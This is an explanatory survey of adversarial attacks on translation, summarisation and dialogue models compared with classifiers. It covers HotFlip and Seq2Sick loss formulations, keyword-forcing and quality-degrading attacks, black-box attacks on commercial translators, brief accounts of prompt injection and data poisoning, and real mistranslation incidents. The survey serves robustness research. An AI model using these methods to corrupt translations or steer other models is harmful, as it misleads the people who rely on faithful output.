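# Adversarial robustness of text generators: translation, summarisation and dialogue compared with classifiers

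## How text generators and attacks on classifiers work

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep behaving correctly when somebody has altered its input to make it fail. Early research focused on classifiers, which assign an input one label from a fixed and usually short list. A spam filter is a classifier, as is a program that marks film reviews as positive or negative. Text generators, such as translation systems, summarisers and chatbots, write text one small piece at a time. An attack can only make a classifier return a wrong label, but it can make a generator fail in many ways, such as reversing the meaning of a sentence it translates, leaving a warning out of a summary, or insulting the user.

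How well attacks on classifiers carry over to text generators depends on how each kind of model works, and readers need only basic arithmetic to understand both.

### Writing one token at a time

A generator reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary holds somewhere between ten thousand and a few hundred thousand of them. Given the input and whatever it has written so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If x is the input and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ are the output tokens, the probability of the whole output is a product:

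P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on the input and on all the tokens before it, so an early error becomes part of the context for every later token. High probability means only that a text is typical. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out that no term in the training objective refers to the world, which is one reason generators hallucinate, or produce fluent text that the source does not support.

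At each step, the model outputs a probability for each possible next token. A separate step, called decoding, picks a token from these. Greedy decoding, one of several methods, always takes the most probable token, which can miss the most probable text. Suppose a translation model gives "The" a probability of 0.6 as the first token and "A" a probability of 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.3 after "The" and 0.9 after "A". Greedy decoding picks "The" and produces a text with probability 0.18, even though the best text beginning with "A" has probability 0.36.

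Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts (the beam width), extends each by one token in every possible way, and keeps the best results. Each added token multiplies the text's probability by a number below one, so ranking by probability alone would favour short texts. To correct for this, implementations usually divide the logarithm of the probability by the length raised to some power. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a range of 0.6 to 1.0 for that power.

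Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, after a temperature setting sharpens or flattens them. Aboulalaâ calculates that if implausible tokens have a combined probability of 3% at each step, pure sampling is almost certain to produce at least one in a text of 500 tokens, and the model then has to continue from it. Most systems therefore exclude the least probable tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, the usual choice in chat products, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9 or 0.95.

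Greedy decoding and beam search give the same output every time for the same input (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). When a chatbot samples its output instead, the same attack may fail on the first try and succeed on the fifth, so anyone measuring the attack needs its success rate even for a single input.

Translation, summarisation and dialogue all fit this scheme. The input x is a sentence in another language for translation, a long document for summarisation, and the conversation so far for dialogue. Beam search suits translation and summarisation, where the input largely determines what the output should be. In dialogue it tends to produce bland, repetitive text, and developers have mostly stopped using it there.

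Translation, summarisation and dialogue systems use two kinds of model. A dedicated encoder-decoder model has an encoder, which turns the source text into vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder, which uses those vectors to write the output. Developers train it for a single task on pairs of texts, such as sentences and their translations. A large language model is a general-purpose generator, which a user or developer can turn into a translator by writing a prompt that contains an instruction followed by the text to translate. The product formula stays the same, but x is now a single sequence of tokens containing both the instruction and the text.

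Current systems can also generate several outputs and choose among them. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to the 2026 round of WMT, the yearly machine-translation competition. A language model wrote a pool of candidate translations for each passage, then language models acting as judges compared the candidates in pairs and voted for a winner. An attack on such a system has to get a bad translation into the pool and make it win the vote.

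### Moving an input across a boundary

A classifier computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two labels tie for the highest score. The simplest classifier is linear with two labels. It computes g(x) = w·x + b and returns "yes" if the result is positive and "no" otherwise, so its boundary is the flat surface where g(x) = 0. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to cross the boundary, even though a person would still expect the original label. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) defines a classifier's robustness at a given input as the size of the smallest change that flips its label.

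An attack on an image can spread small changes over all the pixels. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained a small network that recognised 98.63% of handwritten digits correctly. When they allowed an attack to shift each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 0.41%. Words can't be changed by small amounts like this, so an attacker has to replace one word with another. Every replacement is visible, and many change what the sentence means. Attacks on text therefore look for meaning-preserving changes, which are edits that should leave the correct output the same.

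*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of an attack on a classifier. The classifier is a version of BERT, a language model from 2018 that researchers often adapt for such tasks. It labels "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" changes the label to negative, with a confidence that rounds to 100%, although readers would still see the review as positive.

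An attacker could find the replacement by trying every word in every position, which takes a great many runs of the model. A much cheaper way is HotFlip, the method of Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*. It relies on two quantities that developers already compute in training. The loss L measures how far the classifier's output is from the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to a word's vector gives the direction in which a small movement of that vector would raise the loss fastest. In training, developers adjust the model to lower the loss; the attacker leaves the model alone and alters the text to raise it. For replacing word a with word b at position i, the estimated rise in loss is the dot product of the change in word vector with the gradient:

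score(a → b) = (v_b − v_a) · ∇L, with the gradient taken at position i

In an invented example where each vector has only two numbers, the gradient is (3, −2) and the vector for "perfect" is (0.6, 0.2). If the vector for "spotless" is (0.7, 0.1), swapping it in changes the vector by (0.1, −0.1), which gives a score of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. "Flawless", at (0.7, 0.3), scores 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. "Superb", at (0.5, 0.3), scores −0.5, so that swap should make the classifier more certain of the right label. The attacker picks "spotless" because it has the highest score.

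One forward and one backward pass through the model are enough to rank every possible replacement word at every position. The ranking is only an estimate, because a gradient describes the effect of small changes to the input, and replacing a word is not a small change. Ebrahimi and colleagues combine several replacements using beam search, recomputing the gradient after each one.

The success of HotFlip, an attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues, depended heavily on which changes they allowed. When it could change up to 10% of the characters in a news story, it made a classifier that read text character by character give a wrong label with at least 90% confidence on more than nine texts in ten. The changes had little effect on human readers, whose median accuracy at sorting the stories fell from 87.49% to 85.71%. For attacks that replaced whole words, Ebrahimi and colleagues required the new word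 to be close in meaning to the original, as measured by the model's own word vectors, and to have the same part of speech. They also ruled out replacing words like "the". Under those limits, they could change the classifier's label on only 41 film reviews, 2% of those it had labelled correctly.

An attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet the experimenter's definition of success, and it depends on the search and the limits on it as much as on the model. That 2% is therefore not evidence that word-level classifiers are safe. Morris and colleagues ran several published attacks on one sentiment classifier, which labelled 77.3% of unaltered texts correctly. HotFlip reduced its accuracy to 64.57%. TextFooler, which also swaps words for near-synonyms but starts with the words that matter most to the prediction, reduced it to 2.23%. By contrast, Hummel and colleagues tried a few misspellings,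 extra spaces and a harmless closing phrase on a spam filter, with edits fixed in advance and no search, and flipped no spam message to legitimate. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, gave their attacks up to 512 rounds of edits because they had found that models can look misleadingly robust against a weaker search.

HotFlip is a white-box attack, which means it needs the model's internals, in this case the gradients. TextFooler is a black-box attack, which uses only the model's outputs. Companies seldom publish the internals of their best models, but this gives them limited protection because attacks can transfer, meaning that an attack found on one model can also work on another. An attacker can therefore search on a model they have and try the result on one they don't. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defense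 on Texts* (2020) describes short trigger phrases that researchers found with white-box access and that also worked on other models. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) reports that altered texts written by language models transferred too.

### What changes when the output is a sequence

At each step, a text generator is a classifier whose labels are the whole vocabulary. The HotFlip rule therefore applies almost unchanged, with the loss computed on the output tokens and the gradient still ranking swaps in the input. Tamber and colleagues trace the same idea from HotFlip to later searches for prompts that steer chatbots. TextAttack, software built by Morris and colleagues, splits every attack into a goal, a set of constraints, a way of making edits and a way of searching. Replacing only the goal turns an attack on a classifier into an attack on a translator.

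An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. Both outcomes are easy to check. For a generator, a targeted attack is still easy to define (for example, making a particular word appear), but an untargeted attack requires a definition of what counts as a wrong text. Tamber and colleagues call the space of undesirable outputs "effectively unbounded".

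If an output counts as right only when every token is right, a small loss of accuracy at each step becomes a large one over a sentence. Suppose a translation has 20 tokens, and each is right with probability 0.98 provided that those before it were. The whole translation is then right with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. At 0.95 per token, it is about 0.36. Judging outputs this way can make generators seem far more fragile than classifiers, which make only one decision.

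This calculation is correct, but it doesn't measure the risk. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) dispute the general form of the reasoning, which predicts that long outputs must fail. They argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context and carry most of a text's meaning, while grammar and nearby words largely determine the rest. Their model combines other people's findings, and nobody has yet measured all its quantities on one benchmark. Even without that evidence, token errors clearly differ in the harm they do. Writing "begin" for "start" is harmless, but a missing "not" or a wrong dose can make the whole output wrong. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) accounts for this by defining success as the probability that the output falls within a tolerance of the target that suits the task.

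If only two of the 20 tokens can do harm, and each is correct with probability 0.98, the translation is safe with probability 0.96, compared with 0.67 when all 20 must be correct. But an attacker, unlike ordinary error, can target those two tokens. If an edit to the source lowers the probability for one of them to 0.3 and leaves the other 19 tokens unchanged, the probability of a safe translation drops to 0.29. The average accuracy per token falls only from 0.98 to about 0.95, which could be mistaken for noise.

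### Scoring a translation

Most researchers who attack translation systems measure the damage with one of three automatic scores. BLEU counts how many of the output's words, and runs of up to four words, also occur in a human reference translation, and it penalises outputs that are too short. The chrF score does much the same with runs of characters, so it gives partial credit to a word with the wrong ending. COMET is a neural network that Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) trained on human judgements of translations to predict quality from the source, the output and the reference.

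Word matching can give a high score to a sentence with the wrong meaning. Suppose the reference is "Do not give this medicine to children under two years" and the system's output omits only "not". All nine of the output's words occur in the reference, as do seven of its eight word pairs, six of its seven triples and five of its six runs of four. After the penalty for length, its BLEU score is about 80 out of 100, which is very high, although the error could kill a child. The faithful paraphrase "Children younger than two must not take this medicine" scores zero in the plain form of BLEU because it shares no run of three words with the reference.

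COMET usually agrees better with human judgements. When *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) compared scores with human ratings, COMET was among the two best, while BLEU did little better than chance from Spanish into Esperanto. But on harder material, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports the surprising result that chrF and two other untrained scores beat the trained ones at judging individual passages. It also reports that automatic scores can be too high for fluent text that has little to do with the source. This makes them less reliable for measuring attacks, because an attacked generator often produces such text.

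Human graders can weigh errors by their effect. Under one of the schemes that Lavie and colleagues describe, a minor error counts as one point and a major error as five. In their example, a system translates the Italian for "We don't speak Italian" as "I don't speak Spanish!" Most graders would presumably treat the wrong language as a more serious error than the wrong pronoun.

### Four sources of failure

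A generator's output depends on its input and on what it learned in training, and it can go wrong through either.

A text generator can fail on input that has been altered or is merely unfamiliar. In every attack so far, somebody edits the text without changing its meaning, and the output changes when it should not. Even without an attacker, a translation model trained on parliamentary debates can fail badly on a drug leaflet because of domain shift, a difference in subject or style between the training text and the input. Sometimes the two cases differ only in intent. A misspelling has the same effect on the model whether an attacker chose it or a tired person typed it, though the attacker will have chosen the most damaging one.

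A prompted language model receives the developer's command and the user's document in the same sequence of tokens, and a sentence in the document may read like a command. If the model follows that sentence, the attack is called prompt injection. The attacker adds new content with its own meaning and does not need to keep the edit small or hide it in a synonym. The attack therefore falls outside the limits that most work on classifiers assumes, including those stated in a robustness certificate (a proof that no attack of a stated size can succeed). An injected command as such poses little risk to a conventional classifier, which can only answer with one of its labels, but added text can still cause it to choose the wrong one. Tamber and colleagues found a similar problem in models that score texts for relevance or quality, where inserting an unrelated sentence or a copy of the search query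 could raise the score. Training those models to withstand word swaps did not protect them well against insertions.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker plants examples in the model's training data. Afterwards, the attacker need not change the input at all, or need only include a chosen phrase that triggers the planted behaviour. Xu and colleagues note that such attacks are common where the attacker has access to the training database, for instance when developers collect examples from public websites. Generators learn from enormous amounts of web text, much of which anyone can edit.

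## Forcing chosen words into a translation or summary

An attacker who can edit a source text may want to force a particular word into the output. *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi et al., 2018) gives the example of an English sentence about a policeman who helps protesters. A German translation model should translate "helps" as "hilft". If it wrote "verhaftet" instead, the sentence would mean that the policeman arrests them.

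Seq2Sick is a white-box attack that tries to make a translator or summariser produce either an output that differs from the original output at every position, or one that contains every keyword on a list the attacker chooses, in any position. Cheng and colleagues ignored the easier goal of changing at least one word, because their method achieved it every time and the changed word might be only "the" or "a".

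### Turning a goal into a loss

Let zₜ(y) be the score that the model gives word y at position t of the output, and let sₜ be the word it originally wrote there. To change every position, the attack searches for an input that minimises

L = Σₜ max{ −ε, zₜ(sₜ) − max over y ≠ sₜ of zₜ(y) }

Each term is the original word's score minus the score of its best rival. If the original word scores 7.0 and the rival 5.5, the term is 1.5. An edit that changes the scores to 5.0 and 6.2 lowers the term to −1.2, and the rival replaces the original word. The term has a floor of −ε, so the search gains nothing by extending the rival's lead beyond ε. With ε = 1, for example, the −1.2 counts as −1. A loss that goes flat in this way is called a hinge loss.

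For keywords, the difference runs the other way. It measures how far keyword k trails the best other word, and the attack takes the smallest value over all positions because the keyword has to win only one of them:

L = Σₖ minₜ mₜ( max{ −ε, max over y ≠ k of zₜ(y) − zₜ(k) } )

The mask mₜ stops keywords from competing for the same position. Suppose the keywords are "police" and "arrest", and both come closest to having the top score at position 2. Only one word can go there, so without a mask they would keep displacing each other. Once one keyword has the top score at a position, the mask sets that position's value to infinity, so the other keyword has to go somewhere else.

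### Getting back to real words

Shifting a word's vector along the gradient almost never produces the vector of a real word. Cheng and colleagues tried letting the vectors move freely and replacing each with the nearest real word at the end. This failed on all 100 news sentences they tested, because the nearest real word could be far from the shifted vector.

Seq2Sick therefore projects during the search. After each gradient step it moves every vector to the nearest real word and carries on from there.

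Group lasso, a penalty on the total length of the shifts, keeps the number of edits small. If δᵢ is the shift in the vector of word i, the attack adds Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖ to the loss. The more common penalty squares the lengths, so a shift of length 0.1 adds only 0.01. Nearly every word then moves a little, and most end up as different words. Under the group lasso the same shift adds 0.1, so most words don't move at all.

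A further penalty on the distance from each shifted vector to the nearest word in the vocabulary keeps the search out of empty regions. The whole problem is to minimise

L + λ₁ Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖ + λ₂ Σᵢ min over w of ‖xᵢ + δᵢ − w‖

where xᵢ is the original vector of word i, w runs over the vectors of real words, and each xᵢ + δᵢ must end up as one of them. The last term is zero for any finished sentence, so it matters only along the way.

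### How often it worked

Cheng and colleagues attacked encoder-decoder models built from LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time. Transformers have since largely replaced them. The summariser shortened news sentences to headlines, and the translator turned short English image captions into German. Cheng and colleagues drew the keywords at random from the output vocabulary, leaving out words like "the".

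| Goal | Summaries (Gigaword): success | Words changed, of 30.1 | Translations: success | Words changed, of 11.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different at every position | 86.0% | 2.2 | 89.4% | 3.5 |
| One keyword | 99.8% | 2.0 | 100% | 1.8 |
| Two keywords | 96.5% | 5.0 | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| Three keywords | 43.0% | 8.9 | 69.6% | 5.3 |

On two other sets of news sentences, the attack changed the summary at every position in 84% and 85% of cases, with two or three edits on average. Forcing one keyword into the output was easy in every test, but forcing in three was much harder and, for translation, required replacing nearly half of the caption. With one keyword, the attack succeeded 17% less often against a Transformer whose input was split into pieces of words. Despite these success rates, Cheng and colleagues concluded that text generators are more robust than image classifiers.

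### When the source changes too

One of their examples raises a doubt about the keyword results. The source sentence reports that North Korea is entering its fourth winter of food shortages, and the keywords are "police" and "arrest". The attack replaced "korea" with "detectives" and "entering" with "apprehended", and the summariser wrote "north police arrest fourth winter of food shortages".

The headline is strange, but the altered source sentence now describes detectives apprehending a winter, and a human editor writing a headline for it might well mention police and an arrest. The attack made cruder changes in other examples. It inserted "cops cops" into the source to get the same keywords into a headline about Boris Yeltsin's illness, and inserted the English word "dog" to get the German for "dog sits" into a caption.

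Cheng and colleagues noticed that the inserted words tend to occur near the keyword in the training data. They took this to mean that the model had learned the association but not where to focus. A more charitable reading is that "detectives" and "police" occur together because they are close in meaning, which a summariser ought to have learned.

The other goal, changing the word at every position, doesn't guarantee an error, because a summary can differ at every position and still be right. "Floods continue" and "Yangtze floods continue" have no matching word at any position. In one published example, the source says that Slobodan Milosevic has ordered army units back to barracks and may avoid an attack by NATO. The model first wrote "milosevic orders army back to barracks". When the adversarial attack replaced "ordered" in the source with a name, the headline became "nato may not attack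 kosovo", which the rest of the sentence still supports.

Cheng and colleagues checked whether their edits preserved meaning by running a commercial sentiment classifier on 500 sentences. The label changed for only 2.2%, and they concluded that almost all the edited sentences kept their meaning. But a sentiment classifier sorts texts into a few broad classes, so a sentence can change from reporting a famine to reporting an arrest and still be labelled negative. The check can catch some changes of meaning, but it would miss changes like this one, which are the kind that matters here.

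They also measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability. On one set of news sentences it rose from 102 to 160 with one keyword and to 352 with two. They took this as evidence that the sentences kept their structure, but a rise of that size suggests that many were no longer normal English.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*, measured how common the problem is. They ran Seq2Sick against an English-Chinese Transformer and got one keyword into the translation in 59.17% of cases. Using a bilingual dictionary, they found that in 44.22% of these successes the attack had put an English equivalent of the keyword into the source. Excluding those cases lowers the success rate to about 33%. The true rate may be lower still, since a dictionary would probably not list "detectives" as an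 equivalent of "police".

Attacks that try to remove a word from the translation had the same flaw. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* introduced that goal in 2018, as a way to hide sensitive information or delete a key modifier. When Wu and colleagues replaced 30% of the source words at random, the chosen word disappeared from the translation in 53.89% of cases. In 64.05% of those cases, the edits had removed the corresponding word from the source.

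Their remedy is a stricter task. The attacker picks a source word and, without changing it, must edit the rest of the sentence so that none of the word's dictionary translations appear in the output. The edited sentence must stay fluent and meaningful. Random replacement now succeeded only 10.60% of the time against the Transformer, compared with 47.19% for Seq2Sick, with its loss reversed to remove a word, and 72.91% for a new gradient attack that Wu and colleagues designed for the task. So the weakness is real, even if the older figures exaggerate it. Fluency remained a problem, as human raters judged 34% of a sample of the new attack's sentences meaningful, 60% mediocre and 6% meaningless.

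### Comparing the damage on both sides

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, had already proposed a general rule for attacks meant to lower translation quality. The edit should preserve the source's meaning but destroy the translation's, and the rule weighs these two effects against each other.

Let s be a similarity score between 0 and 1. Call the source x and its edited version x′, the reference translation y, and the model's translations before and after the edit y₁ and y₂. The relative loss in translation quality is

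d = ( s(y, y₁) − s(y, y₂) ) / s(y, y₁)

or zero if the translation did not get worse. The attack succeeds if

s(x, x′) + d > 1

This is the same as requiring d to exceed 1 − s(x, x′), so the translation must lose more similarity than the source did. If an edit reduces the source's similarity to the original by a fifth, the same loss in the translation is not evidence against the model.

In principle, any similarity score can be used. Michel and colleagues asked people to rate pairs of sentences and found that chrF correlated best with their ratings. For French sentences, the correlation was 0.586, compared with 0.415 for BLEU.

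They then attacked translators from French, German and Czech into English, replacing up to three words per sentence in the direction of the gradient. One version could use any word. Another could use only the ten words nearest to the original in the model's vector space. A third could only swap letters inside a word, or repeat its last letter if swapping did not work. For the French "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"), the unrestricted attack replaced "Pourquoi" with "construisant" ("building"), whereas the letter swap gave "Puorquoi". Against the French-English Transformer with a vocabulary of whole words, the scores were:

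| Edits allowed | Source similarity | Relative loss in translation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.732 | 0.247 | 0.979 |
| Ten nearest words | 0.779 | 0.186 | 0.965 |
| Letter swaps | 0.870 | 0.218 | 1.088 |

The unrestricted attack damaged the translation most but fails the test because it damaged the source even more, while letter swaps pass. Across all twelve combinations of language, model and vocabulary, letter swaps always passed, with sums from 1.03 to 1.10. Nearest-word substitutions never passed, and unrestricted edits passed once, by 0.005.

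The rule depends on how well its score measures similarity. chrF compares characters, so it gives high scores to letter swaps, which leave most characters in place. Michel and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that for Czech and German, a score that recognises synonyms rated nearest-word edits as closer to the original than letter swaps. Like BLEU, chrF would also barely change if "not" were deleted. For keyword attacks, Michel and colleagues suggest adjusting the scores for whether the keyword appears in the output and whether its equivalent appears in the source. This adjustment would catch "dog" but probably not "detectives".

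Michel and colleagues also tested whether meaning-preserving edits help in adversarial training, in which developers train the model on attacked inputs paired with the original correct outputs. An LSTM translator from French, trained only on letter-swapped sentences, lost 15.7% of its chrF under a letter-swap attack, compared with 23.6% for the ordinary model. Its score on clean text hardly changed (55.60 against 55.67). A model trained on unrestricted edits did worse than the ordinary one, losing 25.7% under attack and scoring 53.39 on clean text, probably because many of its training pairs were wrong. If an edit turns "why" into "building", the old translation is no longer correct, and the model learns to ignore the source. The improvement was measured only against letter swaps, so it may not extend to other attacks.

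### Later keyword and quality attacks

By 2023 the usual target was a Transformer that took pieces of words as input. Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, changed keyword attacks in two ways. They measured closeness between words with vectors from a language model, GPT-2, because the translator's own vectors, which Seq2Sick had used, are a poor guide to meaning. They also tried to place the keyword at a single position, the one where its score was closest to that of the top-scoring word, and chose the position again after every step.

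On 1,000 news sentences, this attack got the French word for "war" into the translation 99.29% of the time, compared with 86.68% for Seq2Sick. For the German word, the rates were 83.84% and 27.41%. Its edited source sentences were also somewhat closer to the originals than Seq2Sick's, by an automatic measure.

These success rates measure only whether a word appears, and a forced word can be harmless. In one published example, the target was the French "programme", in a sentence about no money from a "rescue package" going on extra bureaucracy. The attack changed "bureaucracy" to "workforce", and the translation changed from "plan de sauvetage" to "programme de sauvetage". Both are reasonable French for a rescue package. The target in this example was the word the model already ranked second, so a synonym is unsurprising. "War" is a better test, but Sadrizadeh and colleagues did not check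 whether the attack had put a word for war into the source, a check that Wu and colleagues later made.

*TransFool* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2023) describes an attack designed to lower translation quality without forcing in chosen keywords. It minimises the sum of the log-probability of the correct translation, the distance between original and edited words in a language model's vector space, and the language model's loss on the edited sentence, which penalises unnatural text. An attack counted as successful if the BLEU score fell below half its original value. Against Marian, a family of open translation models, TransFool succeeded on 69% of English-French sentences, compared with 37% for the nearest-word attack of Michel and colleagues and 27% for an adapted Seq2Sick.

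In one example, the source sentence says that the most eager state is Oregon, which is enlisting 5,000 drivers in an experiment. TransFool replaced "Oregon" with "Quebec". The French translation correctly has "Québec", but this lowers its BLEU score because the reference still has "Oregon". The translation also omits "the most eager", which is a real error because nothing in the edit justifies it.

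To separate the two kinds of change, Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard translated the French back into English and compared the result with the input sentence. On a trained similarity metric, the original sentences scored 0.81 and the edited ones 0.73. The model therefore translated the edited sentences less faithfully, though the gap is much smaller than the fall in BLEU suggests. Human raters also supported the finding. When shown an edited English sentence, they preferred the reference translation of the *original* sentence to the model's translation of the edited one.

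TransFool also passes the test of Michel and colleagues. In a run that used the trained score throughout, source similarity was 0.64 and translation quality fell from 0.73 to 0.32, a relative loss of 0.56. The similarity and the relative loss add up to 1.20. This result slightly favours TransFool, because the attack continued until that same score had fallen far enough.

The edits also transferred to another model. Sentences that the attack built with an English-German model succeeded about 61% of the time against an English-French one, although the attacker queried the target about 24 times per sentence to decide when to stop.

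### Commercial services and language models

An attacker can't see the gradients of a commercial service. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, get round this by using a substitute classifier. The attacker sends about 50 texts to the service, sorts the texts and their outputs into three groups by similarity, and trains a small classifier to predict the group. The attacker then uses a standard word-swap attack to edit a new text, pushing it towards the group furthest from it, and sends the edited text to the service.

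With five tries per text, the attack lowered Google Translate's BLEU score by 27% into French and 47% into Chinese. TransFool lowered it by 21% and 41%. The largest loss, 64%, was on Alibaba's service into Chinese. In these translation tests, Wang and colleagues used only the similarity of sentence vectors, which was about 0.87, to judge whether the source kept its meaning. As with "Oregon" and "Quebec", some of the lost BLEU may come from correct translations of changed words.

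An attacker can alter a recording by tiny amounts, which removes the main difficulty Seq2Sick faced with text. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports targeted attacks on Seamless, a speech-translation model, that worked for any target language. Their success depended heavily on the output language and very little on the speaker's language.

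The most recent test includes translators based on large language models. In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) wanted harder test sentences because current systems score almost alike on the standard ones. They took gradients from a separate model that uses only the source text to predict how well it will be translated. Their stronger method first swaps tokens to make the text as difficult as possible, which produces gibberish, and then swaps more tokens until the text is fluent again according to a language model.

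The method is not designed to preserve meaning. For example, it changed a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting its report to "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today." Kalikman and colleagues therefore judged each translation against the altered source sentence, using scores that need no reference translation. This avoids the flaw in Seq2Sick's keyword results, because a system is not penalised for faithfully translating an odd sentence.

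The average score on xCOMET, a quality metric related to COMET, fell from 0.93 to 0.82 across three systems and five languages. The drop was 0.13 for NLLB, a dedicated encoder-decoder translator, 0.11 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 0.09 for TranslateGemma, an open language model built for translation. The two language models were therefore only slightly more resistant than NLLB. NLLB's errors included leaving out whole sentences and replacing unlikely words with likelier ones. For example, it translated a statement that certain methods "will not mince to people" with diabetes into German as a statement that they were not helpful.

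Much of the drop was possible without gradients. Asking a language model to replace two words and make the text harder to translate lowered the score to 0.86. On a five-point scale, people rated the resulting texts almost as plausible as the originals (4.0 against 4.4). They rated the gradient method's texts only 2.8 for plausibility, even though these were as fluent as the originals by the language model's measure. Human ratings of translation quality fell only from 3.8 to 3.4, with overlapping margins of error. The raters saw only NLLB's translations, so the evidence for Gemini and TranslateGemma consists of automatic scores on sentences that people found implausible.

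## Translations that reverse the meaning

Translation services have reversed the meaning of sentences without any attacker. On 15 October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself next to a bulldozer on Facebook. The Arabic caption meant "good morning". Facebook's software translated it as "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew, according to a Haaretz report quoted in Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017). Israeli police arrested the man on suspicion of incitement. Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*, writes that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post, and that the police noticed their mistake only while questioning him. Facebook admitted the error in a statement quoted in The Forward's *Palestinian Arrested After Facebook Translates 'Good Morning' As 'Attack Them'*.

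Magid reports that a single letter separates the colloquial greeting from "hurt them". Readers of Language Log, who had no access to the system, guessed at other causes of the error, including confusion with a word for "slaughter" and a rare dictionary sense of the greeting's verb, "to attack by morning".

In June 2019, during mass protests in Hong Kong, Google Translate rendered "I am sad to see Hong Kong become part of China" into Chinese with "happy" in place of "sad". Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported the error in both simplified and traditional characters. According to the Taipei Times (2019), reporters reproduced it and got similar errors with some other countries and territories. An hour later the translation was correct. Replying to a complaint on its support forum, *Is Google a mouth piece for China?* (2019), Google said that automatic systems can make "unintentional mistakes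 like translating a negative to a positive". Another forum contributor suspected that malicious users had abused the feature that lets the public suggest translations. That would be data poisoning, but Google gave no details that could confirm or rule this out.

Newer systems make such errors too. In July 2025 Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted a message in Kannada mourning an actress. Meta translated it into English as an announcement that Siddaramaiah himself had died. Meta apologised and said it had fixed the problem, but the BBC's *Meta apologises after auto-translated post declares India minister 'dead'* (2025) found that in the new version the dead actress was paying "his last respects".

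In January 2026 Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, sent good wishes to the president of the Maldives in Dhivehi, the Maldivian language. Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, translated the message as saying that the Maldivian government was at the forefront of "anti-India campaigns". NDTV's *Grok AI Mistranslates PM's Maldives Post, Inserts "Anti-India Campaigns"* (2026) prints both texts, which have so little in common that the error was a hallucination, not one wrong word. Singh (2026) reports that Grok's team later updated the translation. Two months later X began to translate posts to and from Japanese automatically. Unseen Japan's *Japanese Social Media Auto-Translation* (2026) points out that readers may no longer realise they are reading a translation, which makes them less likely to doubt it.

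### Why one missing word is enough

A single token often determines whether a sentence affirms or denies something. Suppose the reference translation is "The drug is not safe for children" and a system leaves out "not". All six words of its output occur in the reference, as do four of the five word pairs. The correct translation "The drug is unsafe for children" matches only five of six words and three of five pairs.

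Researchers usually add up these matches over a whole test set before computing BLEU, and the dangerous translation contributes more matches than the correct one. In a set of 2,000 sentences, a few missing negations would hardly change the total.

Opposites are also easy to confuse because they occur in similar contexts. Both "happy" and "sad" fit in "I was ... to see her", for example. Language models learn word vectors from these contexts, so the vectors for "happy" and "sad" can lie close together. An attack that picks replacements by closeness alone may swap a word in the source for its opposite, and a translation that reverses the original meaning is then correct.

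Negation was a serious weakness of earlier neural translators. *It's not a Non-Issue* (Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) tested 17 translation directions and found that negation in the source sometimes reduced translation quality by more than 60%. *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) found that the most frequent negation error was leaving the negating word untranslated. Information about the negation had usually reached the decoder, and the amount did not correlate with whether the word was omitted, so developers couldn't expect to find the missing "not" by inspecting how information flowed through the model.

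Current language models do much better. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that multilingual models preserve negation accurately, though they make slightly more errors on negated sentences than on positive ones. Because automatic scores are poor at detecting reversals, the study used another language model to classify the main clause of each translation as affirmative or negative.

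Recent models still mishandle negation in tasks other than translation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that they gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37% to 71% of cases, for instance answering "Madrid" when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain. Translation is probably easier because the model only has to translate the "not", without working out what follows from it. However, these studies used ordinary sentences, and an attacker can search for the rare ones that cause errors.

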